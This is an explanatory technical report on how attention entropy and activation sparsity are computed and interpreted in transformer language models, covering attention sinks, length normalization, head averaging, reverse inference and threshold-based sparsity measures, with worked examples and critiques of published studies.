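# Attention and activation statistics as measures of computation in language models

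## What these statistics are and what they are used to claim

A language model turns a text into a prediction, usually of the next word, through a long series of calculations that produce millions of intermediate numbers. These are too many to read one by one, so researchers condense them into a few statistics. Attention statistics describe how widely a model spreads its weight over the words of a text while it processes one of them. Activation statistics describe what share of the model's internal units are active. Researchers can compute both from a single run over a text, with no further training, but interpreting them is harder. A researcher who finds that attention is more spread out on hard questions than on easy ones could conclude that the model is uncertain, confused or gathering more evidence, but the statistic alone gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations over the others.

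### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, split about 8% of the words in the newspaper data used in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) into more than one token. Each token begins as a vector (a list of numbers). The model carries this vector, called the token's hidden state, through a stack of layers, each of which updates it twice. Attention first adds information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of processing each token separately.

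Attention runs in several heads side by side. Each head derives three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each visible token j, exponentiates the results and divides by their total:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

(GPT-2 and many other models first divide each dot product by a constant.) The weights are positive and sum to one. They form the head's attention distribution at that token, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors using those weights. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 100 tokens produces 14,400 attention distributions (12 × 12 × 100).

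A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. In that case, the weight often goes to a sink token, which is a token (usually the first) that receives a large share of attention whatever its content.

Which tokens are visible depends on the type of model. BERT is an encoder, in which each token can draw on the whole text before and after it. GPT-2, like the models behind today's chatbots, is a decoder. A causal mask sets the weight on all later tokens to zero, so the fifth token can draw only on the first five, itself included. The number of visible tokens in a decoder therefore grows with position, which is one reason raw entropies from different positions are not comparable without the normalization described in the next section.

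The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. The MLP activation is the longer vector after the nonlinearity, and researchers call its entries neurons. In T5-Base, Google's encoder-decoder model, a hidden state has 768 entries and an MLP activation has 3,072. Some models use the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so many neurons output exactly zero. Smoother functions give small nonzero values instead of most of those zeros.

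### What entropy and sparsity summarise

Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its weight over tokens. It is the sum of each weight times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. For example, when a decoder reaches the last word of "The dog chased it", one head might put 0.70 of its weight on "dog" and 0.10 on each of the other three tokens. The large weight contributes 0.70 × 0.357 = 0.250 and each small one 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total of 0.94 nats. The entropy would be 0 if all the weight were on one token, and ln 4, or 1.39, if it were spread evenly over the four. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalized entropy of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 (own arithmetic, with invented weights).

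If the weights on "dog" and "The" are swapped, so that "The" gets the 0.70, the entropy is still 0.94, because entropy doesn't depend on which token holds which weight. Yet the head may have been linking a pronoun to its noun before the swap, and may be attending to a sink token and contributing almost nothing after it.

Activation sparsity is the degree to which an activation vector's content is concentrated in a few entries. The simplest measure counts the nonzero entries. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a trained T5-Base an average of 2.7% of entries are nonzero, or about 83 neurons out of 3,072 (own arithmetic). The count doesn't show which neurons are active, so two texts could activate entirely different sets of 83 neurons and have the same sparsity. Other definitions account for the size of the entries and can disagree with the simple count,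 so a study has to state which one it uses.

### Where the readings came from

The link between low entropy and specialization goes back to early work on BERT. Clark and colleagues averaged the entropy of each of BERT's 144 heads over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Some heads in the lower layers were so broad that they gave no single word more than about 10% of their weight, and their output was roughly an average of the whole sentence. Clark and colleagues used entropy only to separate focused heads from broad ones. Their evidence for specialization came from a different test, which treated the word a head attended to most as its prediction of a grammatically related word and scored these predictions against annotated sentences. One head in layer 8 matched direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. The best fixed-position rule, such as always choosing the word two places to the left,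 reached 40.0%.

In the same year, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) reported that the most important and "confident" heads of a translation model had consistent roles, often ones a linguist would recognise. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in an English–Russian encoder lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. The specialized heads were the last to be removed.

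Later work makes the shortcut from entropy to specialization explicit. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) write that low entropy can signify a specialized head and that high entropy implies uncertainty about which element matters. They had trained BERT further on nested list problems, such as finding the maximum of a list that contains the minimum of another list. Layers 6 and 10 had some of the lowest entropies and the attention maps that looked most orderly. The last layer had broad attention, which they attributed to the model combining all the tokens to produce its answer. The paper therefore interprets high entropy as uncertainty in general, but as integration in the last layer. Both interpretations may be right, but the entropy measurements were not enough to distinguish between them.

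Interest in inactive neurons came from engineering. A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the result, so suitable hardware could skip its multiplications. Li and colleagues found that about half of the entries are nonzero in a network with random starting weights, and that training brings the average down to the 2.7% above. This percentage is a nearly literal measure of how much of the computation is needed, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model has learned. When they trained an image classifier on random labels, in every layer fewer than 10% of neurons were active, even though there was no meaningful relation between image and label to learn.

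The idea that diffuse attention indicates interference comes from psycholinguistics. In the cue-based theory of sentence processing, a reader who reaches a verb uses its features as cues to retrieve its subject from memory. In "the key to the cabinets are", an example from Timkey and Linzen's *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), "key" matches the cue for a subject and "cabinets" matches the cue for a plural, so both are candidates. Ryu and Lewis applied this idea to GPT-2 in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (2021), reasoning that if attention is a kind of retrieval, attention spread over several words is a sign that several memories compete. Their measure is still used, for instance in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026). But the original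 evidence was narrow. As Oh and Schuler point out in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022), it rested on one head that specialized in linking verbs to subjects, and a version of the measure aggregated over heads did poorly at predicting how long people take to read ordinary text.

### Reverse inference

Brain researchers faced this problem earlier. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on optical brain imaging, explains that learning, surprise and attention activate it too. An active amygdala therefore does not show that a person is afraid. Inferring a mental process from a measured activation is called reverse inference. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) argued that such inferences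 are not deductively valid but still provide some information, and that how much they provide depends on selectivity, meaning how rarely the activation occurs without the process.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the process is present after seeing the signal equal the prior odds times the ratio of how often the signal occurs with the process to how often it occurs without it. Suppose that low entropy appears in 80% of the cases where a head fetches the relevant word, and that the prior odds are even. If low entropy also appears in 60% of the other cases, observing it raises the probability only from 50% to 57%. If it appears in 10% of them, the probability rises to 89% (own arithmetic, with invented frequencies). Studies of language models usually report something about how often the signal occurs with the process, but the conclusion depends at least as much on how often it occurs without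 it.

There is good reason to think that attention heads often have low entropy without solving the task at hand. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, a marker that carries no content of its own. Small changes to that attention hardly affect BERT's output in those layers, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. Several other heads mostly attend to the next or previous word. Both patterns can produce low entropy.

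High entropy is just as ambiguous. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *When Context Misleads* that a model may need diffuse attention to collect enough information from the context, so it does not necessarily indicate interference. High entropy can also come from idle heads. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), heads that do not focus on the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones, and their attention maps are noisy. An idle head can therefore have low entropy if there is a sink token to attend to, or high entropy if there is none.

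### Four claims of rising strength

Studies that use these statistics make claims of very different strength, often in the same paragraph. It helps to separate four of them:

1. The difference claim: the number differs between two sets of inputs.
2. The tracking claim: the number follows a property of the task, such as its difficulty or whether the model's answer is correct.
3. The mechanism claim: the number reflects a part of the computation that produces the answer.
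4. The ranking claim: the number can put models in order, or help someone choose between them.

A claim that a statistic differs between two sets of inputs needs a fixed definition of the statistic, a sample from each set, and a test that corrects for the number of heads or layers examined. Anyone who tests all 144 heads of BERT at the usual 5% level should expect about seven "significant" differences even if no real differences exist (own arithmetic). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that, in a BERT with random weights, tests without a correction for multiple comparisons still found activation patterns that correlated with the sentiment of film reviews.

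Even a statistically sound difference doesn't establish its cause. Takmaz and colleagues gave Dutch language models short stories in which Megan eats a pear and the next morning "again" eats an apple. The story also mentions another fruit that she did not eat, which is an apple in one version and a second pear in the other. Mentioning the apple tends to make the false "again" seem acceptable to human readers. Attention entropy at the word "again" differed between the two versions in a number of heads. But only one version contains the word "pear" twice, and a head that responds only to repeated words could show the same difference.

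A tracking claim requires measuring the property separately for each item and showing that the relation holds on new data after accounting for simpler explanations. Oh and Schuler first predicted human reading times from word length, word position, word frequency and surprisal (how improbable the word was according to GPT-2), then found that adding attention statistics improved the prediction on held-out data. Researchers should also specify the direction of the effect beforehand. Interference slows readers down in some sentences, as *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) recounts, and speeds them up in the ungrammatical ones that Ryu and Lewis studied, so a hypothesis that diffuse attention is associated with a change in reading time in either direction would be too easy to confirm.

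A statistic can track difficulty closely without helping to produce the answer, just as a computer's fan speeds up under load but does none of the arithmetic. Testing the mechanism claim therefore requires an intervention, usually ablation, which removes or replaces a component's output to see how the model's behaviour changes. Takmaz and colleagues silenced the 25 heads with the largest entropy differences. Surprisal at the critical word stayed the same in the story with two pears but changed in the other conditions, which is evidence that these heads do something relevant. However, the main text reports no comparison with 25 randomly chosen heads, so it is hard to say how special these heads are. The method also blanked out the heads' outputs but left their attention weights in place. It therefore tested whether the heads matter, but not whether the spread of their attention matters, which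 the entropy reading depends on.

The ranking claim compares models rather than inputs, so the statistic must mean the same thing in networks that differ in width, depth, number of heads and tokenization. Often it doesn't. When Li and colleagues widened the MLPs of T5, the percentage of nonzero neurons fell but their number rose, so whether the wider model counts as sparser depends on which measure is used. Averages over heads have a similar weakness. If a model can lose most of its heads with almost no drop in performance, as the translation encoder of Voita and colleagues could, the average mostly describes heads that hardly matter.

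A ranking also has to agree with some outcome that people care about, such as accuracy, across enough models to rule out luck. With three models, a statistic unrelated to quality will still put them in the right order one time in six (own arithmetic). In principle, a ranking that matched outcomes across many models could be trusted without any account of the mechanism, but only for models much like those. On a smaller scale, Ballout and colleagues used attention patterns to choose between layers of one model. They trained layer 10 alone because its patterns were clear, and on the easier of their two list tasks it reached 86.1% accuracy, against 80.8% for the last layer alone. They did not report the same test for layer 6, which had the lowest entropy in both of the short examples they analysed.

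## Computing attention entropy

The entropy formula takes one line of code, but a model produces thousands of attention distributions for a single text. A researcher must choose which distributions to use, which tokens to leave out, how to correct for length and how to average the entropies. These choices can change the size of a result and even its direction.

The following four studies all use attention entropy, but no two compute the same quantity. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* uses attention entropy to predict how long people take to read each word of a story. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, relate it to gender bias in text classifiers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, use it to sort the tokens that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026),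 in *Counting on Thinking*, measure it in models that are counting letters.

| Study | Tokens whose attention counts | Layers | Order of operations | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* | every word of a story | top layer | entropy per head, then sum over heads | share of the maximum |
| Zayed and colleagues | every token of a sentence | sum over all layers | average the heads, then entropy | raw |
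| Li, Wu and colleagues | generated tokens | one middle layer | average the heads, then entropy | share of the maximum |
| Xue and colleagues | the position just before the answer | five layers | entropy per selected head, then average | share of the maximum |

### Shannon and Rényi entropy

For an attention distribution with weights p_1 to p_N, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

where a weight of zero contributes zero. Code has to handle that case explicitly, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and multiplying it by zero gives an undefined result. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead of nats, but the normalized entropy is the same either way.

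Some researchers use the 2-Rényi entropy instead:

H₂ = −ln Σ p_j²

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution pick the same token. Like Shannon entropy, H₂ is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln N when all tokens have equal weight. Between these extremes, H₂ depends mainly on the largest weights, whereas a long tail of small weights can add a lot to Shannon entropy.

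Shannon entropy and 2-Rényi entropy can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose head A gives 0.70 of its weight to one token and 0.01 to each of thirty others, while head B divides its weight equally among three tokens. Head A has the higher Shannon entropy, at 1.63 nats against 1.10, but the lower 2-Rényi entropy, at 0.71 nats against 1.10 (own arithmetic). Researchers who report "attention entropy" should therefore specify which one they used. Below, "entropy" means Shannon entropy.

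### Choosing tokens, layers and heads

Each attention distribution is computed for one token, called the query token. In a study of reading, the natural query is the word that the person is reading. In a study of answers, it is the position just before the answer, because a decoder predicts each token from the hidden state of the token before it. A decoder's surprisal at a word therefore comes from the position before the word, but *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* computes attention entropy at the word itself.

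Attention entropy measured at the position before the answer covers only the last step of the computation, so it can miss what a model does while reasoning in writing. Xue and colleagues showed models one letter per turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They used regression to estimate how strongly the letter at each position influenced the answer, and compared this with where the final query attended. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest. When they reasoned in writing first, all positions had nearly equal influence, yet the final query still attended mostly to the first and last letters. In the examples Xue and colleagues inspected, the models had gone back over the letters while reasoning, and the final query drew partly on the counts they had written down.

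Queries near the start of a text cause a different problem in decoders because they can attend to only a few tokens. For this reason, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) used only queries from the second half of each text in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, which studies why GPT-2 attends so heavily to the first token. They also cut every text to 40 tokens.

The choice of layers affects comparisons between models. Zayed and colleagues add up the entropies of all layers, so the maximum grows with depth. For a 20-token sentence, it is 35.9 nats for a 12-layer model and 71.9 for a 24-layer one (own arithmetic). Using a single layer avoids this, but researchers should choose it before seeing the results. Li, Wu and colleagues fixed layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and note that using another layer could change how the tokens are sorted. Many newer models also contain layers that attend only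 to a window of recent tokens, which makes N smaller, or layers without softmax attention, which have no attention distribution. Xue and colleagues recorded five layers per model, all with full attention.

Heads differ in function, so an average over all of them mixes attention to the task with everything else the heads do. To avoid this, Xue and colleagues divided the conversations into two halves, found the smallest set of heads that accounted for at least 90% of the attention to the letters in one half, and measured those heads in the other. Choosing and measuring heads on the same data would have favoured heads that stood out by chance. In their experiment with repeated games, this left 15 heads in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model. However, the selection itself affects the measured entropy, because heads that give a lot of weight to the letters have less left for a sink token.

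### Getting the weights out of the model

Much of the software that runs language models does not return attention weights. Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, compute a head's output block by block and never store the full table of weights, which saves time and memory. A researcher who needs the weights has to switch to a slower implementation, usually called "eager" attention, or compute the entropy inside the attention code. When the software returned no weights, Xue and colleagues ran the same text through the model again with eager attention. The two runs should give the same predictions apart from rounding errors, which is worth checking.

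Storing every attention weight takes a lot of space. For a text of 4,000 tokens, a model with 144 heads has 2.3 billion attention weights, or about 4.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, but only 576,000 of them belong to the last query (own arithmetic). Li, Wu and colleagues computed the entropies during training without keeping the full attention weights.

Attention entropy usually can't be measured for models that run on someone else's servers. In the letter-counting study, three of the seven models ran through an online interface that returned only the scores of the 20 most likely tokens, so the attention results cover the other four.

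### What a sink token does to the entropy

Padding tokens, which bring short texts up to a common length, should have zero weight and not count towards N. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* also excludes the query token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, which suits a theory about retrieving earlier words.

Whether to exclude the sink token matters much more. Let s be the sink's share of the weight, and let q_j be the weights of the other tokens after rescaling them to sum to one. Each of those tokens then has an original weight of (1 − s)q_j, and the entropy is

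H = −s ln s − Σ (1 − s) q_j [ln(1 − s) + ln q_j]

Because the q_j sum to one, this simplifies to

H = h(s) + (1 − s) H_rest

where h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes, the sink and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy among the other tokens.

Suppose the sink has 0.9 of the weight and the head spreads the rest evenly over 100 other tokens. The entropy is 0.325 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.786 nats, and the normalized entropy is 0.17. Without the sink, the normalized entropy is 1.0. If the head put all of the remaining weight on one token, the normalized entropy with the sink would fall from 0.17 to 0.07. If the sink's share fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and the rest stayed evenly spread, it would rise from 0.17 to 0.31 (own arithmetic). When a head has a strong sink, its entropy therefore depends mostly on the sink's share and little on how the head distributes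 its attention over the actual text.

Excluding the sink can also distort averages across heads. A head with 99% of its weight on the sink adds almost nothing from the other tokens, but after rescaling, its last 1% counts as much in the average as all the attention of a head that puts little weight on the sink. Reporting s and H_rest separately avoids this, as does weighting each head's H_rest by 1 − s before averaging. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* instead scales each attention weight by the length of the vector it multiplies. Sink tokens often have short value vectors, so this tends to reduce their share without anyone having to identify them.

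Identifying attention sinks takes some care because the sink is not always the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. But delimiters and words with little meaning can also be sinks in decoders. In BERT, heads in early layers often attend most to the marker that opens the text, those in middle layers to the separator, and those in deep layers to punctuation.

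The survey gives a formula that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than τ times the average over all tokens, and mentions 1,000 as a value for τ. Each query's weights sum to 1, so the average total is 1, and no token in a text of L tokens can receive more than L. With τ at 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink (own arithmetic). A more useful baseline is the share a token would receive if every query spread its attention evenly. In the 40-token texts of Ran-Milo and colleagues, the first token would then receive an average of 0.034 from queries in the second half. In GPT-2's layers 4 to 11, it receives 0.563, more than 16 times as much (own arithmetic for the baseline and the ratio).

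### Why sinks form

The most common explanation for attention sinks, which Clark and colleagues suggested for BERT's separator token, is that they let a head do nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reports that one head in Llama 2-7B is active on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text. That switch would affect a comparison of attention entropy between code and prose, regardless of how difficult the prompts were.

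Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require a sink. In his task, a text contains an opening token, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of the tokens up to that point, excluding the opening token. Everywhere else it must output zero. If a position that should output zero gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token, its output can be close to zero only if the head's value transformation reduces that token's content to almost nothing. But the trigger position uses the same transformation, so it could no longer recover the content it has to average. The weight therefore has to go to the opening token, which has no such content.

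The theorem states that in a one-layer model, the weight on the opening token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger as the largest error goes to zero. For models with more layers, it guarantees this only in at least one layer at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the same task with no weight on the opening token.

Training may also produce sinks that the task doesn't need. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and many combinations of weights and vectors give the same sum. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analyse a simplified head that learns the weights and value vectors together, starting from equal weights. They prove that an idealised form of gradient descent ends with all the weight on one token, even though solutions with evenly spread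 weights exist. A token whose value vector is slightly more useful than average gains weight, which leads to larger updates to its value vector, and these increase its weight further. Their model omits much of a real transformer, including the single value transformation that all tokens share.

These two results are compatible, since a sink can be necessary for some tasks and a by-product of training on others. Researchers dispute how much each contributes in large trained models. Some researchers propose a different function for sinks, such as preventing the hidden states of different tokens from becoming too similar.

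Ran-Milo and colleagues traced GPT-2's attention sink, its heavy attention to the first token, to an interaction between a constant in the queries, the first position's encoding after the first layer's MLP, and a few columns of the key matrices. Setting the query constant to zero reduced the average attention on the first token from 0.563 to 0.251. Giving the first token the second position's encoding reduced it to 0.017, whereas erasing the word in the first position left it at 0.561. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position and hardly at all on the word.

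But other transformers form sinks without query constants, without MLPs or without position codes. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer from this that sinks meet a computational need, which training can satisfy using whichever components the model has. A bias in softmax training would produce the same pattern. Gated attention is better evidence for the "do nothing" explanation because it keeps softmax but can turn down a head's output directly, and Ran-Milo and colleagues note that sinks don't appear in it.

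### Correcting for length

The maximum entropy of one attention distribution depends on the number of visible tokens. It follows from the fact that ln x is never greater than x − 1. If m of the N visible tokens have nonzero weight, then summing over those m tokens gives

H − ln N = Σ p_j ln(1/(N p_j)) ≤ Σ p_j (1/(N p_j) − 1) = m/N − 1 ≤ 0

So H is at most ln N, and it reaches ln N only when all the weights are equal.

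The maximum entropy summed over all T queries in a text grows faster with length than the maximum for a single query. In an encoder, every query can attend to T tokens, so the maximum sum is T ln T. In a decoder, the i-th query can attend to i tokens, so the maximum sum is ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln T, which equals ln T!. For a text of 10 tokens, these maximums are 23.0 nats for the encoder and 15.1 for the decoder. For 20 tokens, they are 59.9 and 42.3 (own arithmetic). Doubling the length therefore multiplies the maximum by 2.6 in the encoder and 2.8 in the decoder, so a longer prompt can appear to make attention more diffuse even when the heads behave the same way. Dividing the sum by T only partly corrects this, since the decoder's average maximum still rises from 1.51 to 2.12 nats.

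The standard remedy is to divide each query's entropy by its own ln N before averaging. This excludes the first token in a decoder, because its ln N is zero. According to *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, Oh and Schuler found that their regressions on reading times failed to converge without this normalization.

Dividing entropy by ln N corrects for the maximum growing with text length, but it doesn't remove every effect of length. The table shows values calculated for this report for two hypothetical heads as the text gets longer. The fixed-set head always divides its attention equally among the same ten tokens. The fixed-score head gives one relevant token a score 5 points higher than all the others before the softmax.

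| Visible tokens | Fixed-set head: entropy | Fixed-set head: normalized | Fixed-score head: weight on relevant token | Fixed-score head: entropy | Fixed-score head: normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 6.40 | 0.93 |

As the text grows, normalized entropy makes the fixed-set head look more focused and the fixed-score head look more diffuse, even though neither head changes how it works.

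The fixed-score head illustrates a general result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). If the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of tokens N grows, because each new token adds at least a minimum amount to the softmax's denominator. The paper extends this to all heads with global attention in transformers with a finite vocabulary. In an experiment, a model trained on sets of at most 16 items spread its attention more and more evenly as the sets grew beyond that size.

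The result also means that dividing entropy by ln N does not fully remove its dependence on N. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, no weight can exceed e^δ/N. The entropy is then at least ln N − δ, and the normalized entropy is at least 1 − δ/ln N, which approaches 1 as N grows for fixed δ (own arithmetic).

This result applies in the limit, and real models may behave differently at ordinary lengths. To keep 0.9 of its weight on one token, a head like the fixed-score one needs a score gap of 6.8 with 100 visible tokens and 9.1 with 1,000 (own arithmetic), and a trained model can have gaps that large. *SSA* (2025) is about the opposite failure, in which a large gap makes attention collapse onto a single token whether or not it is relevant. Varre and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues, who link very low entropy in long sequences to scores that increase with the logarithm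 of length. The effect of length therefore needs to be measured in each model.

Whether attention appears to become more focused or more diffuse can depend on whether entropy is normalized. In the letter-counting study, models played ten games in one conversation, and Xue and colleagues found that normalized entropy fell from 0.630 in the first three games to 0.607 in the last three. All the earlier games stayed in the context, so the number of visible tokens kept growing. If the context was about 1,000 tokens long in the early games and more than about 1,300 in the later ones, raw entropy rose even though normalized entropy fell (own arithmetic).

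Other remedies keep the maximum constant. Li, Wu and colleagues use several of them as checks on their main measure:

- Top-k entropy keeps only the k largest weights and rescales them to sum to one, so its maximum is ln k at any length. It ignores how much weight lies outside the top k. With k set to 10, a head that attends evenly to 10 tokens gets the same score as one that attends evenly to 1,000.
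- Fixed-position entropy uses only the first 256 visible positions. Its maximum is constant once the text is at least that long, but it includes a sink at the start and leaves out all recent text. For a query at position 3,000, it covers less than 9% of the visible tokens (own arithmetic).
- Ranking tokens within each response, for instance by labelling the 20% with the lowest normalized entropy, removes overall differences between responses. It therefore can't show whether attention is more diffuse on hard prompts than on easy ones. Later tokens in a response also still see more text than earlier ones.

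Comparing texts of equal length at the same query position works better than any of these. When that isn't possible, researchers can plot entropy against the number of visible tokens for each condition and check whether the difference between conditions holds at every length.

### Averaging over heads

Suppose one head puts all its weight on "dog" and another puts all its weight on "chased". Each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. But if a researcher averages the two distributions first, the result has a weight of 0.5 on each word and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

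Averaging the heads' attention distributions before computing entropy never gives a lower value than computing each head's entropy and then averaging. The difference between the two values measures how much the heads' distributions differ. If each of twelve heads puts all its attention on a different token of a 20-token text, the averaged distribution has a normalized entropy of 0.83, even though each head's own entropy is zero (own arithmetic).

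Xue and colleagues compute the entropy of each head and then average, whereas Li, Wu and colleagues average the attention weights across a layer's heads first and then compute the entropy. Li, Wu and colleagues can therefore fairly describe a layer as drawing on diffuse context for a token, but this doesn't show that any single head had diffuse attention, because several focused heads with different targets would give the same result. Computing both versions takes almost no extra compute once the attention weights are available.

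Applying a softmax to attention weights that are already normalized causes a more serious problem. Zayed and colleagues average the weights over heads, which gives a distribution that sums to one, and then apply another softmax before computing the entropy, a procedure they credit to Attanasio and colleagues (2022). Because attention weights lie between 0 and 1, the second softmax can't give any token more than e (about 2.72) times the weight of another. If all the attention is on one of ten tokens, that token ends up with a weight of 0.23 and each of the others with 0.085, so the normalized entropy is 0.97 when it should be 0. With 100 tokens it is 0.998 (own arithmetic).

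The values still tend to rise as attention spreads out, but their range is so narrow that the percentage changes in entropy plotted by Zayed and colleagues can't be compared with those in other studies. Their findings on fairness don't depend on this calculation, because they changed the spread of attention directly by multiplying the scores by a constant before the model's own softmax. Two simple tests would reveal the error. The entropy function should return 0 when one token has all the weight and ln N when all N weights are equal.

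## Computing activation sparsity

Unlike attention weights, activations can be negative and don't sum to a fixed total. Their typical size differs between layers and models, and in most current models almost none are exactly zero. A researcher therefore has to decide which vector to measure and what counts as inactive before choosing a formula.

### Which vector

In most current models, the feed-forward block is a gated linear unit (GLU), which has three matrices instead of two:

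FFN(x) = W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x))

Here σ is a smooth nonlinearity, usually GELU or SiLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The version with SiLU is called SwiGLU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) distinguishes four vectors in this block: the input x, the up-projection W_u x, the gate σ(W_g x), and the intermediate vector, which is the product of the up-projection and the gate. The intermediate vector is the MLP activation, but papers on activation sparsity have studied the others too, and the measured sparsity depends on which vector is used. In Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, Szatkowski and colleagues could set 50% of the intermediate vector's entries to zero with little loss of accuracy, but only 23% of the gate's.

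The hidden state is the running sum of everything the layers have added for a token, and no nonlinearity acts on it directly. A near-zero entry in it may only mean that positive and negative contributions cancelled out, whereas a near-zero MLP activation means that a neuron adds almost nothing to the block's output. The term "last hidden state" is also ambiguous, because some software returns it before the model's final normalization layer and some returns it after that layer has multiplied each entry by its own learned constant.

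### Counting zeros and small entries

After ReLU, the share of exact zeros is easy to compute and needs no tuning, but it needs a breakdown by layer and by neuron. In T5-Base, 2.7% of entries are nonzero on average, but the figure ranges from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. The average would also be about the same whether 97% of the neurons never fired or every neuron fired on 3% of tokens. To check for this, Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron fired in the first encoder layer of a T5-Base, using about 410,000 tokens. Every neuron fired at least occasionally, a few fired about half the time, and about 93.5% fired on fewer than 10% of tokens.

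Counting zeros does not work for smooth nonlinearities such as GELU and SiLU. For an input of −3, ReLU outputs 0, but GELU outputs −0.004 and SiLU outputs −0.14 (own arithmetic). To count zeros in an image classifier that normally uses GELU, Li and colleagues trained it with ReLU instead, which lowered its accuracy slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58%. The resulting count describes the ReLU version of the network rather than the original.

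A common alternative is to count the entries whose absolute value is below a threshold ε. With ε at 0.01, the GELU output above counts as inactive and the SiLU output does not, although both neurons received the same input. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria. The threshold count fails the criterion that multiplying every entry by the same constant should leave the sparsity unchanged. Hurley and Rickard also consider its heavy dependence on ε a drawback.

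### A fixed threshold measures scale

Suppose the entries of a vector follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The share of entries below 0.01 in absolute value is 0.8% if the standard deviation is 1, 38% if it is 0.02, and 62% if it is 0.0115 (own arithmetic). Shrinking every entry by 42.5% is enough to raise the share from 38% to 62%, which looks like a large rise in inactivity even though the relative sizes of the entries haven't changed.

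Such a change in a hidden state may have little effect on the model's computation, because a normalization layer rescales the hidden state before each block processes it. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the vector by its root mean square (RMS, the square root of the average squared entry) and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. If every entry shrinks by 42.5%, so does the RMS, and the block receives practically the same input as before. The model also normalizes the last hidden state before predicting a token, so shrinking that state leaves the prediction unchanged.

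Scale does have some effect in the middle of the network, because each block adds its output to the hidden state, and the same output changes a small hidden state more than a large one. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) note in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the hidden state grows with depth in models that normalize before each block. Fewer entries will therefore tend to fall below a fixed threshold in later layers, whatever those layers compute.

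A threshold count is unreliable for MLP activations, even though their scale affects the output, since they usually go straight into W_d without normalization. Doubling every entry of W_u and halving every entry of W_d doubles the activations but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. If the activations were Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, this change would reduce the share with magnitude below 0.01 from 38% to 20% (own arithmetic).

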